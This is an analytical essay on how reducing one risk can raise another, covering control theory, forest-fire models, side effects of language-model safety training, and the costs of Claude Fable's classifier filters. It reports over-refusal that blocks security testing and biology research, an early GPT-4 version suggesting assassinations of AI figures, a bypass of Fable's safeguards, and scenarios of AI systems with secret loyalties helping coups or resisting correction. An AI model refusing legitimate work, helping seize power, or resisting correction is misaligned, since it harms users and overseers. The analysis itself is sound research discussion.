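The trade-off is worse for a system that is unstable without feedback, such as a broomstick balanced on a hand. Without feedback, a slight tilt grows exponentially at some rate p, and the integral equals πp instead of zero, so feedback causes more amplification than reduction overall, even with a perfect controller. If the system has several unstable modes, p is the sum of their rates.

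For a stick of length L with all its weight at the top, p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity. A shorter stick falls faster. If a person's available bandwidth is Ω, the lowest constant value of |S| that they can achieve across it is e^(πp/Ω). Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 10 to 15 radians per second. With a value of 12, the formula gives:

| Length of stick | Growth rate p, per second | Lowest possible \|S\| |
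|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 50 cm | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 25 cm | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 13 |

This is why most people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to improve its performance, which left it violently unstable at some lower speeds, with p at about 6. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, and the pilot needed good control up to about 3. These three numbers give a lowest possible peak in |S| of e^((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.7. A peak below about 1.3 would have guaranteed the usual military safety margin for errors in the timing of the controls. Several teams spent a long time looking for a controller that met the military rules, but none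 found one. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without an accident.

*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a later NASA study by Grauer, checked this calculation against detailed models of the X-29. The figure of 40 was about right, but Stein had wrongly attributed it to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the computers. Grauer found that the limit came mainly from the hydraulic actuators and the control software. One part of the software had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40, so the limit was partly a result of the design rather than fixed in advance by the hardware.

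Grauer also tried the method on the X-59, a supersonic aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to make a quieter sonic boom. The integral gave a pessimistic result, but direct checks showed acceptable safety margins. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for designing an aircraft. If it is too imprecise even for an aircraft, where engineers can measure every quantity in the equation, a government could hardly use it to predict how much one safety programme will worsen another risk.

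### Highly optimised tolerance

Bode's integral is about disturbances at different frequencies, but a model from physics deals more directly with expected and unexpected hazards. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that when designers or natural selection tune a system to perform well against known disturbances, it becomes very resistant to those and very fragile to others.

They illustrate this with a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each square either has a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it has a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The forester knows where sparks are most likely to land and wants as many trees as possible left standing on average.

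If the forester plants at random, adding trees helps only up to a point. On a large grid, once trees fill about 59% of the squares, most of them join into one huge cluster, and a single spark can burn nearly everything. Planned planting can do much better. Carlson and Doyle's program planted trees one at a time, always on the square that gave the best expected result, and more than 90% of the grid still had trees after an average fire. The program left lines of empty squares as firebreaks, with more of them where sparks were common, so the largest patches of trees were where sparks were rare.

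This forest has two weaknesses that a random one lacks. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. And if sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones, because a spark is more likely to land in a large patch.

A smaller invented example shows the size of the effect. Two foresters each divide 100 hectares into eleven patches. One expects 95% of sparks to land in the southern half, so she makes ten 5-hectare patches there and one 50-hectare patch in the north. The other makes eleven equal patches of about 9.1 hectares.

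| | Tuned forest | Even forest |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss if 5% of sparks land in the north | 7.25 hectares | 9.1 hectares |
| Average loss if 50% land in the north | 27.5 hectares | 9.1 hectares |
| Largest possible fire | 50 hectares | 9.1 hectares |

The tuned forest is better if fewer than about 9% of sparks land in the north. That is not far above the expected 5%, so the forester is relying heavily on that estimate.

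### Criticism of the forest model

Carlson and Doyle's forester maximises the average number of surviving trees, which amounts to minimising expected loss, and accepts a rare, enormous fire as a result. The model is therefore not a good argument against focusing on the worst case, though it may look like one because the American reactors were also tuned to one kind of accident. In the invented example, the forester who follows maximin chooses the even forest, which also copes with the change in the sparks. A design becomes fragile when it is closely tuned to a particular forecast, whether the planner optimises for the worst case or the average.

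Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, made a related criticism. They point out that maximising the average can lead to ruin even if the firebreaks are perfect and the forecast is right, because very large fires are not rare enough. They therefore gave the forester some aversion to risk, by scoring a fire that burns a share s of the forest as

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

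When α is 1, the forester wants to minimise the average loss. Lower values of α penalise large fires more heavily. When α is −3, for example, losing 90% of the forest is about 140 times as bad as losing half of it, and losing all of it is infinitely bad.

On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the forester who maximised the average kept 90.4% of the possible trees. With α at −3 the figure was 90.0%, and with α at −5 it was 88.8%. In return, very large fires became much rarer, and fires that burned the whole forest disappeared. As in the packing problem, some protection against the extreme required only a small loss in the average. Newman and colleagues conjectured that the cautious design would also cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and changes in the sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. They also noted that caution could mean a larger loss in other models.

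Whether more caution spreads protection more evenly or concentrates it seems to depend on the problem. In the forest, more caution meant breaking up the large patches in places that the average-maximiser had neglected. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) found the opposite when it used a simulation to decide how to divide measurements among 50 possible sensor sites. Every method put almost all the weight on five sites or fewer, and the methods most averse to rare, bad results concentrated it most narrowly.

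The forest model also fits real forests badly. It produces a power law, a pattern in which the number of fires above a given size falls by the same factor each time the size increases tenfold. Newman and colleagues calculate that this factor should be about 32, but in records of real forest fires it is only about 3, so large fires are much more common than the model predicts. *Re-inventing Willis* argues that Carlson and Doyle get their power law only by assuming three other power laws. Even a good fit would not show that careful design caused the pattern, since *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a model of biological extinction with similar mathematics and no designer.

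Carlson and Doyle say that the model does not represent any specific system and has little to do with forest management. They use it to suggest what to look for in other systems. The internet, for example, keeps working well when a router is lost but is very sensitive to software bugs. They also mention that engineers commonly accept slightly less than the best possible performance in exchange for more tolerance of surprises.

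### Why total risk is not conserved

Bode's integral is a theorem about feedback loops, and it holds constant a sum of logarithms of sensitivity, not an amount of harm. In the example above, the total disturbance fell by almost nine-tenths while the integral stayed at zero. The waterbed effect therefore does not imply that every reduction in one risk must increase another. Expected loss covers hazards that may be unrelated, and no theorem keeps it fixed, so repairing a river bank can reduce flood losses without making ice storms more deadly.

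Even in a feedback loop, a designer can relax the limit by giving the controller better information. Bode's result applies to a controller that detects a disturbance only through its effects. Some controllers also get advance warning, as a driver does by seeing a hill ahead. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) proves that such warning loosens the limit by an amount that depends on how much information arrives per second. With a complete advance description of the disturbance, the controller can cancel it entirely. A better sensor can therefore reduce errors at some frequencies without increasing them at others.

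Another option is to change the system so that it needs less control. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was stable at full power but unstable at low power, where extra steam strengthened the nuclear reaction and produced more steam. When the power began to surge, the control rods moved in at full speed but were still too slow. Operating rules prohibited running for long at such low power, but Stein criticises the designers for relying on written rules and letting operators switch off the automatic shutdown circuits. Equipment that kept the reactor out of its unstable range would have made control much easier.

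More resources can also lower several risks together, as when a town can afford both the spillway and the winter measures.

The engineers face a strict trade-off between P and Q only because the table contains just two designs. Suppose they find a design R that loses 48 in a major accident and 29 in a common one, at the same price. Graham and Wiener call such a design risk-superior, and the engineers would choose it under either maximin or expected loss without needing any probabilities. The clear instruction that operators at Three Mile Island never received would have been an improvement of this kind. Designers have to trade one hazard against another only when they have run out of such improvements. Whether they have depends on the particular plant or town and can't be determined from the mathematics.

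## Safeguards in AI models that shift risk

Engineers can often repair one part of a plant without changing the rest, but this is harder in a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and each of its answers depends on many of them. To stop a model from doing something, developers usually show it examples and adjust the parameters to make the unwanted answers less likely. This also changes the model's other answers, because they depend on the same parameters.

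Suppose a model has only two parameters. Raising the first by one unit raises risk A by 3 and lowers risk B by 1. Raising the second by one unit raises A by 1 and B by 2. Training the model to reduce risk A lowers each parameter in proportion to its effect on A, say by 0.03 and 0.01. Risk A then falls by 0.10. The change in the first parameter raises risk B by 0.03 and the change in the second lowers it by 0.02, so B rises by 0.01 overall.

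With other numbers, B could have fallen too. For small adjustments, the general rule is

change in B ≈ −η × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …)

where η (eta) is the size of the step, and a and b are each parameter's effects on A and B. If most parameters push both risks the same way, the sum is positive and training against A lowers both. The mathematics therefore gives a reason to expect side effects, but only measurement can show whether they are good or bad.

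### Adversarial training

Researchers first studied this problem closely in programs that classify images. By 2014 they knew that changes too small for a person to notice could make such a program mistake one object for another. The usual remedy is adversarial training, here on the most damaging of these altered images. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues tried this on a standard collection of small photographs and got these accuracies:

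| | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The defence greatly improved accuracy on images that attackers had altered, but lowered it by about eight points on unaltered images. If every mistake is equally bad, the defence is worth using only when attackers have altered more than about 16% of the images.

In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that making a classifier resist attacks can unavoidably reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. In their artificial problem, one feature of each image is hard to alter and gives the right answer, for example, 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly linked to the right answer. Together they are almost always right, but an attacker can reverse them all with tiny changes. Any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary images can then be at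 most 19% accurate under attack, whereas one that uses only the hard-to-alter feature is 95% accurate in both cases.

Defences against different attacks can also conflict. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed in 2019 that making a network better at resisting slight changes to every pixel can make it worse at resisting large changes to a few. Networks they trained against several kinds of attack resisted each kind less well than networks trained against that kind alone.

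It is less clear how much of this loss is unavoidable with real images. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that the categories in common image collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, at least in principle. They attributed the loss to the training methods, so better methods might reduce it.

### Thirty-two defended language models

Language models can fail in more ways than image classifiers, so a defence can affect more risks. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured these effects across three kinds of risk: safety (harmful content and help with crime), fairness (stereotypes and bias) and privacy (leaks of personal information). The paper first appeared in October 2025 as *From Defender to Devil?*, and they later expanded it.

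Meng and colleagues began with three small models, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They applied six defences to each model, one at a time, to make 18 defended models. Two defences targeted safety, two fairness and two privacy. Some trained the model to prefer acceptable answers to unacceptable ones. Others used "unlearning", which trains a model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour. The team then added 14 defended models that other researchers had released, with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. A few of these were made by editing the parts of a network linked to stereotypes, or by adding noise during training so that no single example affects the model much.

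There were nine tests, three for each kind of risk. After a safety defence, for example, Meng and colleagues ran the six tests for fairness and privacy. They put the same questions to the original and the defended model five times, and calculated

relative change = (score after − score before) ÷ score before

A higher score always meant more risk. They counted a change as real if its P value was below 0.05, and left out 26 comparisons in which the scores were close to zero. Of the remaining 166, 128 (77.1%) showed a real change:

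| Defended models | Raised another risk | Lowered another risk |
|---|---|---|
| Own models, safety defences | 9 | 17 |
| Own models, privacy defences | 11 | 12 |
| Own models, fairness defences | 22 | 8 |
| Models from other researchers | 41 | 8 |
| **All** | **83** | **45** |

A defence raised another risk in half of the comparisons and lowered one in about a quarter. Chance alone would produce only about eight apparent changes in 166 comparisons.

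The results for safety defences are the best evidence against a general rule that defences worsen other risks. In the controlled tests, safety defences lowered other risks almost twice as often as they raised them. On the larger Llama model, direct preference optimisation lowered all five fairness and privacy risks that Meng and colleagues kept in their count. The share of improper requests for private information that the model failed to refuse fell from 46% to 23%. But the same method made the smallest Llama model's judgements about privacy 28% worse, so a developer can't assume that a defence that works well on one model will work well on another.

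Simple tests sometimes missed the harm. One released version of the language model Mistral had been through unlearning for safety. It refused every direct request for private information both before and after unlearning, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen no change in privacy. But when the researchers tried to get the model to reveal email addresses from a public archive of company emails, the share of correct answers rose from 34% before unlearning to 54% after. The share of stereotyped statements that the model agreed with also rose, from 19% to 49%.

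Any further training, not just a defence, might affect a model's other risks. Meng and colleagues tested this by taking four cases in which a defence had raised another risk and training the original models on school mathematics problems for a similar amount of time. This training lowered the affected risk in two cases and raised it in the other two, but by less than the defence had. In the most striking case, a fairness defence made Gemma 56% more likely to comply with requests for help with illegal acts, while mathematics training made it 20% more likely. Ordinary training therefore has side effects too, but it doesn't explain the whole increase in these four cases.

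### What the count leaves out

The 77.1% figure measures how often risks changed, not how much harm resulted. Some relative changes are large only because the starting point was low. For example, a 33% fall in one of Gemma's privacy tests was a drop from 2.4% to 1.6%. Adding up the nine scores would not give a defence's net effect, because a point of toxicity and a point of privacy leakage measure different things. Finding the net effect would require estimating the harm that each failure causes in use.

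The 166 comparisons also overlap, because each defended model supplies up to six of them and four of the released models are variations on one original. The five runs repeated the questions but not the training, so they cannot show whether training the same defence again would affect the same risks. Meng and colleagues tested each defence alone, on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A company that combines several defences and checks for side effects before release may do better or worse than these results suggest.

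### Neurons that raise one risk and lower another

Meng and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' neurons, which are small units whose activity depends on the input. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to a risky answer by raising its activity from zero to its normal level and adding up the effect on the answer's probability. Some neurons made one risk more likely and another less likely, much like the first parameter in the invented model.

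In seven cases, they reset between 52 and 296 of these neurons in a defended model to their activity before the defence. This reversed between 21% and 95% of the change in a stand-in measure for the other risk. Resetting equal numbers of other neurons in the same layers reversed at most 9%, and the difference was clear in six of the seven cases. This is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the side effect, but in several cases most of the change must have had other causes.

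The finding suggested freezing the parameters tied to those neurons, or holding them fixed, during defence training while the rest adapt. In the two-parameter model, freezing the first parameter means the same step lowers A by only 0.01 instead of 0.10, but B falls by 0.02 instead of rising. In five real cases, freezing offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk, and the defence still met its original target. A figure above 100% means the other risk ended up lower than before the defence. Models trained with freezing also did slightly better on a test of general knowledge than models with the ordinary defence. In Graham and Wiener's terms, freezing is a risk-superior measure, though so far only for a handful of small models.

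### Blocking harmless requests

A developer can put a filter around a model instead of changing its parameters. Meng and colleagues left such filters out of their study. The usual kind is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Its main side effect is over-refusal, which means that it also blocks harmless requests.

Models can over-refuse even without a classifier. The three small models that Meng and colleagues started with refused between 37% and 48% of a set of harmless questions that people had written to test for excessive caution. With a classifier, the developer can choose how much over-refusal to accept. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a wider "safety margin" lets fewer dangerous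 ones through and gives some protection when a user gets round part of the classifier. It made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of harmless ones will stop 99 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. If the developer widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests but blocks 5% of harmless ones, it will stop on average 0.9 more harmful requests and 30,000 more harmless ones, or about 33,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. If each blocked user loses a minute, the total is about 550 hours, which is a small loss compared with an attack on a hospital. The loss is greater if a few of those users were trying to fix the hospital's software.

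The real figures are less complete. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Because it averages over all users, it also doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt security engineers or biologists, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers look for. On the benefit side, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch found no technique that unlocked a wide range of dangerous help.

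### What defenders lose

When Fable blocks a request, it usually passes it to an older Claude model, which gives a weaker answer. The people most affected include those whose work reduces the risk the filter targets. Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, still blocks penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and find the weak points before others do. It also blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Anthropic relaxed its biology filter in August, it kept the block on virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Those fields include work on vaccines and antidotes.

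Even a clearly defensive request can trigger the filter. In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff describes an independent evaluation in which someone asked Fable 5.2 for a plan to make an application more secure and received an answer from the older model. This is a single case, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

The filters also affect work in other fields. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) compared Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with and without the strictest safeguards. On long technical tasks that involved no cybersecurity, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards had intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be much smaller or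 larger than five points.

Passing flagged requests to an older model can create a small new hazard. Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which paddo quotes, rated Fable with its safeguards slightly less aligned than Mythos alone, because the older models answer some requests that the classifier correctly flagged and Mythos would have refused.

Monitoring for misuse can also reduce customers' privacy. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, says that Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to detect new attacks and patterns of abuse across several requests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that would keep this data in storage the customer controls, and offered eligible customers zero data retention until the system was ready. If the new system detects abuse as well as Anthropic says,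 most of this trade-off between privacy and detecting abuse will have come from where the company stored the data.

Secrecy about a safeguard can make its side effects worse, because a researcher who doesn't know about a block may trust a poor answer instead of using another tool. At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models, without telling users when it did so. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after complaints and made the limits visible. The company warned that users might see more mistaken blocks while it refined the classifiers.

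### One model in two forms

Safeguards are difficult mainly because an attacker and a defender can send the same request. Anthropic has responded by offering one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Checking who is asking adds information that the request does not contain, much as advance warning does for a feedback controller. This lets the company loosen the filter for some defenders without loosening it for every attacker.

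The benefit to approved defenders seems large. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its measures of vulnerability discovery compared with the previous version. But Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, said in June that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". Anthropic had about 200 partners at the time, up from 50. Small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software also have flaws to fix, and may find it harder to get approval. According to paddo, the programme for life scientists accepted only American organisations when it opened in September.

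Admitting more organisations helps with this but creates more places from which access could leak. An attacker might steal an employee's login, or an employee might misuse it. Suppose that each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of such a leak, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak a year is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

for n organisations. This is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and a leak would not necessarily lead to an attack, since the company can watch for unusual use and close the account. But the calculation shows why the last organisation on the list matters as much as the first, and why a programme that grows tenfold needs much better security at each member to keep the total risk level.

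Vetted access also leaves defenders dependent on a few decisions by the company and the government. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on both forms of the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both forms for everyone, including the defenders who were using Mythos. Access to Fable returned on 1 July. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, although researchers at the US government's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were very strong. The company then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic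 is right about the technique, the classifier hinders programmers while reducing risk very little.

Business customers without direct access to Mythos can use it through Claude Security, a tool that scans their own code and reports flaws. This avoids some of the problems above, because customers get much of the protective benefit while an intruder who takes over an account has less freedom than with the model itself.

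### Falling costs

Over-refusal has fallen quickly since the launch of Fable 5. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that an update had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, and that users should see far fewer of these switches on everyday health and educational questions. The later versions reduced blocks further:

| 2026 | Change, by Anthropic's measurements |
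|---|---|
| August, Fable 5 | about 85% fewer biology requests passed to a weaker model |
| September, Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer mistaken cybersecurity blocks |
| November, Fable 5.2 | about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If the two biology figures measure the same thing, by November the filter was blocking about a tenth as many biology requests as in June (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09). Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. If so, much of the over-refusal in June was unnecessary for safety and happened because the company released the model before refining its imprecise classifiers.

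Part of the improvement came from a change in policy rather than greater precision. The September figure fell partly because Anthropic began to let Fable users look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. This change reduces mistaken blocks, but it also helps attackers find flaws. The November figures count all blocks, so they would also have fallen if the classifiers had started to miss more dangerous requests. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to publish the share of harmless requests that each version blocks and the share of dangerous ones that it lets through, measured on the same sets of requests each time.

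## Trade-offs between catastrophic risks

Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable mostly trade a lower chance of disaster against many refused requests. The choice is harder when a safeguard against one catastrophe makes another more likely. Putting the worst risk first then gives no clear answer, because either catastrophe could be considered the worst, and the maximin rule cannot rank two equally bad outcomes. Total expected loss can still be compared, but this requires probabilities for events, most of which have never happened.

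### Steering asteroids

In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan and the planetary scientist Steven Ostro pointed out that a country able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push a harmless one onto such a course. They estimated that an asteroid more than about 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill over a billion people, mostly through starvation and disease. One hits Earth naturally about every 500,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. At 1.5 billion deaths per impact, the expected loss is 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about 3 million a year from smoking at the time.

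To misuse the technology, somebody would have to find a suitable asteroid, reach it with nuclear explosives and steer it into Earth. Making 1991 OA hit Earth in 2070, for example, would take explosions totalling about 60 megatons. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids of around a kilometre or more that crossed Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough to steer into the planet. But there were probably about 2,000 orbit-crossing asteroids of that size, so with a complete catalogue, a suitable one would come along about every five years. Even the search for dangerous asteroids would therefore make misuse a little easier.

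Sagan and Ostro still thought the search was reasonable, at an estimated cost of $300 million over 30 years. They advised cataloguing asteroids first and developing the means to deflect them only after finding one on a collision course. There would probably be decades of warning before such an impact, so waiting would do almost no harm. Comets from the outer solar system are the exception, because there may be only a few months' warning. Comets might make up a quarter of the danger, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against long-period comets was unaffordable and would bring unacceptable risks of its own.

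Their figures imply that even a deflection system that removed all the natural risk would increase total risk if it created more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per century (about 1 in 500,000 a year) of an equally deadly misuse.

It is doubtful that anyone would choose such a weapon. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, from the donor-advisory organisation Founders Pledge, points out that Earth is a tiny target, so making an asteroid miss is much easier than making it hit. The weapon would also be slow, visible and usable only once, and other countries might deflect it. A government that wanted to win a war would have little use for it, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons cheaper. Sagan and Ostro had accepted that making an asteroid hit Earth is harder than making it miss, though not by orders of magnitude, and they were thinking of tyrants who might not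 care about military usefulness.

Founders Pledge has the better argument about motives, since almost anyone would rather wait for a cheaper weapon. Still, it is hard to show from motives alone that a risk is below 1 in 500,000 a year, and the argument doesn't cover accidents. Scharf, in *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, describes the concern that a small error could move the point of impact from one country to another that had thought itself safe, and perhaps start a conflict.

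In 2022, NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid. This method needs no explosives, and Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, considered what nuclear explosives would add. If other methods are available, nuclear explosives may be necessary only for the largest asteroids and those about to hit. A stockpile kept for asteroids could do harm long before anybody used it, because it would give governments a reason not to disarm. *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, a 2015 article by Baum reprinted by TRANSCEND Media Service, says that impacts that threaten civilisation happen about once in 100,000 years and that nuclear war is clearly more likely.

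A small increase in the chance of nuclear war could therefore outweigh the whole benefit. Baum could not say whether the chance would increase, because nuclear weapons make wars more destructive but may also deter countries from starting them. In a summary of the same title for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), Baum judged, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would probably raise total risk. The benefit is also uncertain, because engineers may never be able to try the method on a real asteroid. Palmer (2025) notes that a test in space would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

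### Few hands or many

Sagan and Ostro considered preventing misuse either by letting many countries have the technology, so that each could stop the others, or by letting only the United Nations have it. They thought both were unrealistic, but governments face the same choice with any technology that a few people could use to kill a great many.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for tight control in 2019. He asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people, and each would be able to do it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually invent something that almost certainly devastates civilisation, unless policing and international government are much stronger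 by then. In the most extreme version of this policing, everybody would wear a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could intervene in time.

A government with that much power could use it for other purposes. Bostrom acknowledged that building the means to run a police state is risky even if nobody intends to run one. GCRI lists world government among the measures that might prevent one catastrophe but cause another, in this case a totalitarian state.

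AI may make this danger worse. In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued that it could remove an old protection against coups, the need for many people's help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials might not refuse. The report describes three dangers: leaders might openly build AI systems that are loyal to them, somebody might give a system a secret loyalty, or a small group might have sole access to the systems that are best at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Restricting AI to a few people or organisations directly increases the third danger.

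The argument for a strict trade-off is weakest where it treats having few holders of a dangerous system as the same as having one. Suppose each organisation holding such a system has a 0.5% chance a year of letting it leak to a terrorist. Suppose also that the chance of one holder seizing power is 8% a year with only one holder, and falls in proportion to the number of holders because they watch and resist each other.

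| Holders | Chance of a leak | Chance of a seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

These figures are invented and rounded, and they treat the two catastrophes as equally bad. In this example, total risk halves when the number of holders falls from sixteen to four, then doubles when it falls to one. Nobody knows the real figures. The number of holders can also be misleading, since four companies offer little protection if one government can command them all.

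The best response to the dilemma is to restrict access to a technology while dividing control over it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. The extreme surveillance in Bostrom's example is needed only if people can make the weapon from ordinary materials. A real nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors have been able to monitor without watching everyone. Training the most capable AI models takes many specialised chips, which governments might monitor similarly, but a model is easy to copy once it exists.

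### Alignment and misuse

Restricting AI to trustworthy people matters more if the AI does what it is told. *Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, examines whether this creates a dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

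The argument that a misaligned AGI is dangerous has two premises:

1. An AGI would be able to overpower humanity.
2. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an AGI with unintended goals would have a reason to take it.

The argument that an aligned AGI is also dangerous has three:

1. An aligned AGI does what its controllers want.
2. Some controllers will want to dominate or kill other people.
3. They could not carry out a long and complicated plan with an AGI that did not reliably follow their instructions.

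If all five premises are true, alignment reduces the risk of an AI takeover but increases the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the first argument credible but not proven. One objection is that moderate power may serve an AI's goals as well as extreme power. They reply that developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, for which more power is nearly always useful.

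The second argument depends on whose wishes the AGI follows. An AGI aligned with everyone's interests would not help one person enslave the rest, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment does not by itself imply a high risk of misuse. Whether alignment raises that risk in practice depends on the techniques and who can use them.

Current alignment techniques work for bad goals as well as good ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can repeat the process with different preferences. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested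 assassinating leading figures in AI and gave names and reasons. OpenAI did not release that version. It trained GPT-4 further to refuse such requests, which was also alignment, this time with what the company wanted.

Aligning AI with its developer can therefore reduce misuse by the public while making misuse by the developer easier. Guest and colleagues call the second effect the "bad principal problem". Their remedies include keeping malicious groups away from large computing clusters and limiting the publication of powerful models' parameters. These remedies would leave fewer people in control of powerful AI, so they could increase the danger of a coup.

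Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name robustness research as one way to reduce the trade-off. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when somebody tries to trick it, without giving anyone finer control over that behaviour. This should make misuse harder and need not make a takeover more likely. But a perfectly robust system would also resist correction if its developers had given it the wrong goals. If developers can always correct an AI, however, someone who steals it could redirect it in the same way.

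Changes outside the model may avoid this problem. Slowing a race between developers, requiring independent tests before release and making companies liable for harm would plausibly reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without raising the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that alignment may still be worth doing even if it always increases misuse to some extent, and Guest and colleagues expect well-chosen alignment work to be highly beneficial. Researchers have measured the side effects of defences in small models, but nobody can yet run the decisive experiment on an AGI.

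### Safer systems and bolder laboratories

Safety work can also increase danger by making people willing to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other safety measures found little or no effect of this kind, but the evidence for it in stock-car racing seems strong.

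The economist Philip Trammell has applied the idea to a laboratory that is developing dangerous AI. The model in Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, has four quantities:

- S is the amount of safety work, which people outside the laboratory do first.
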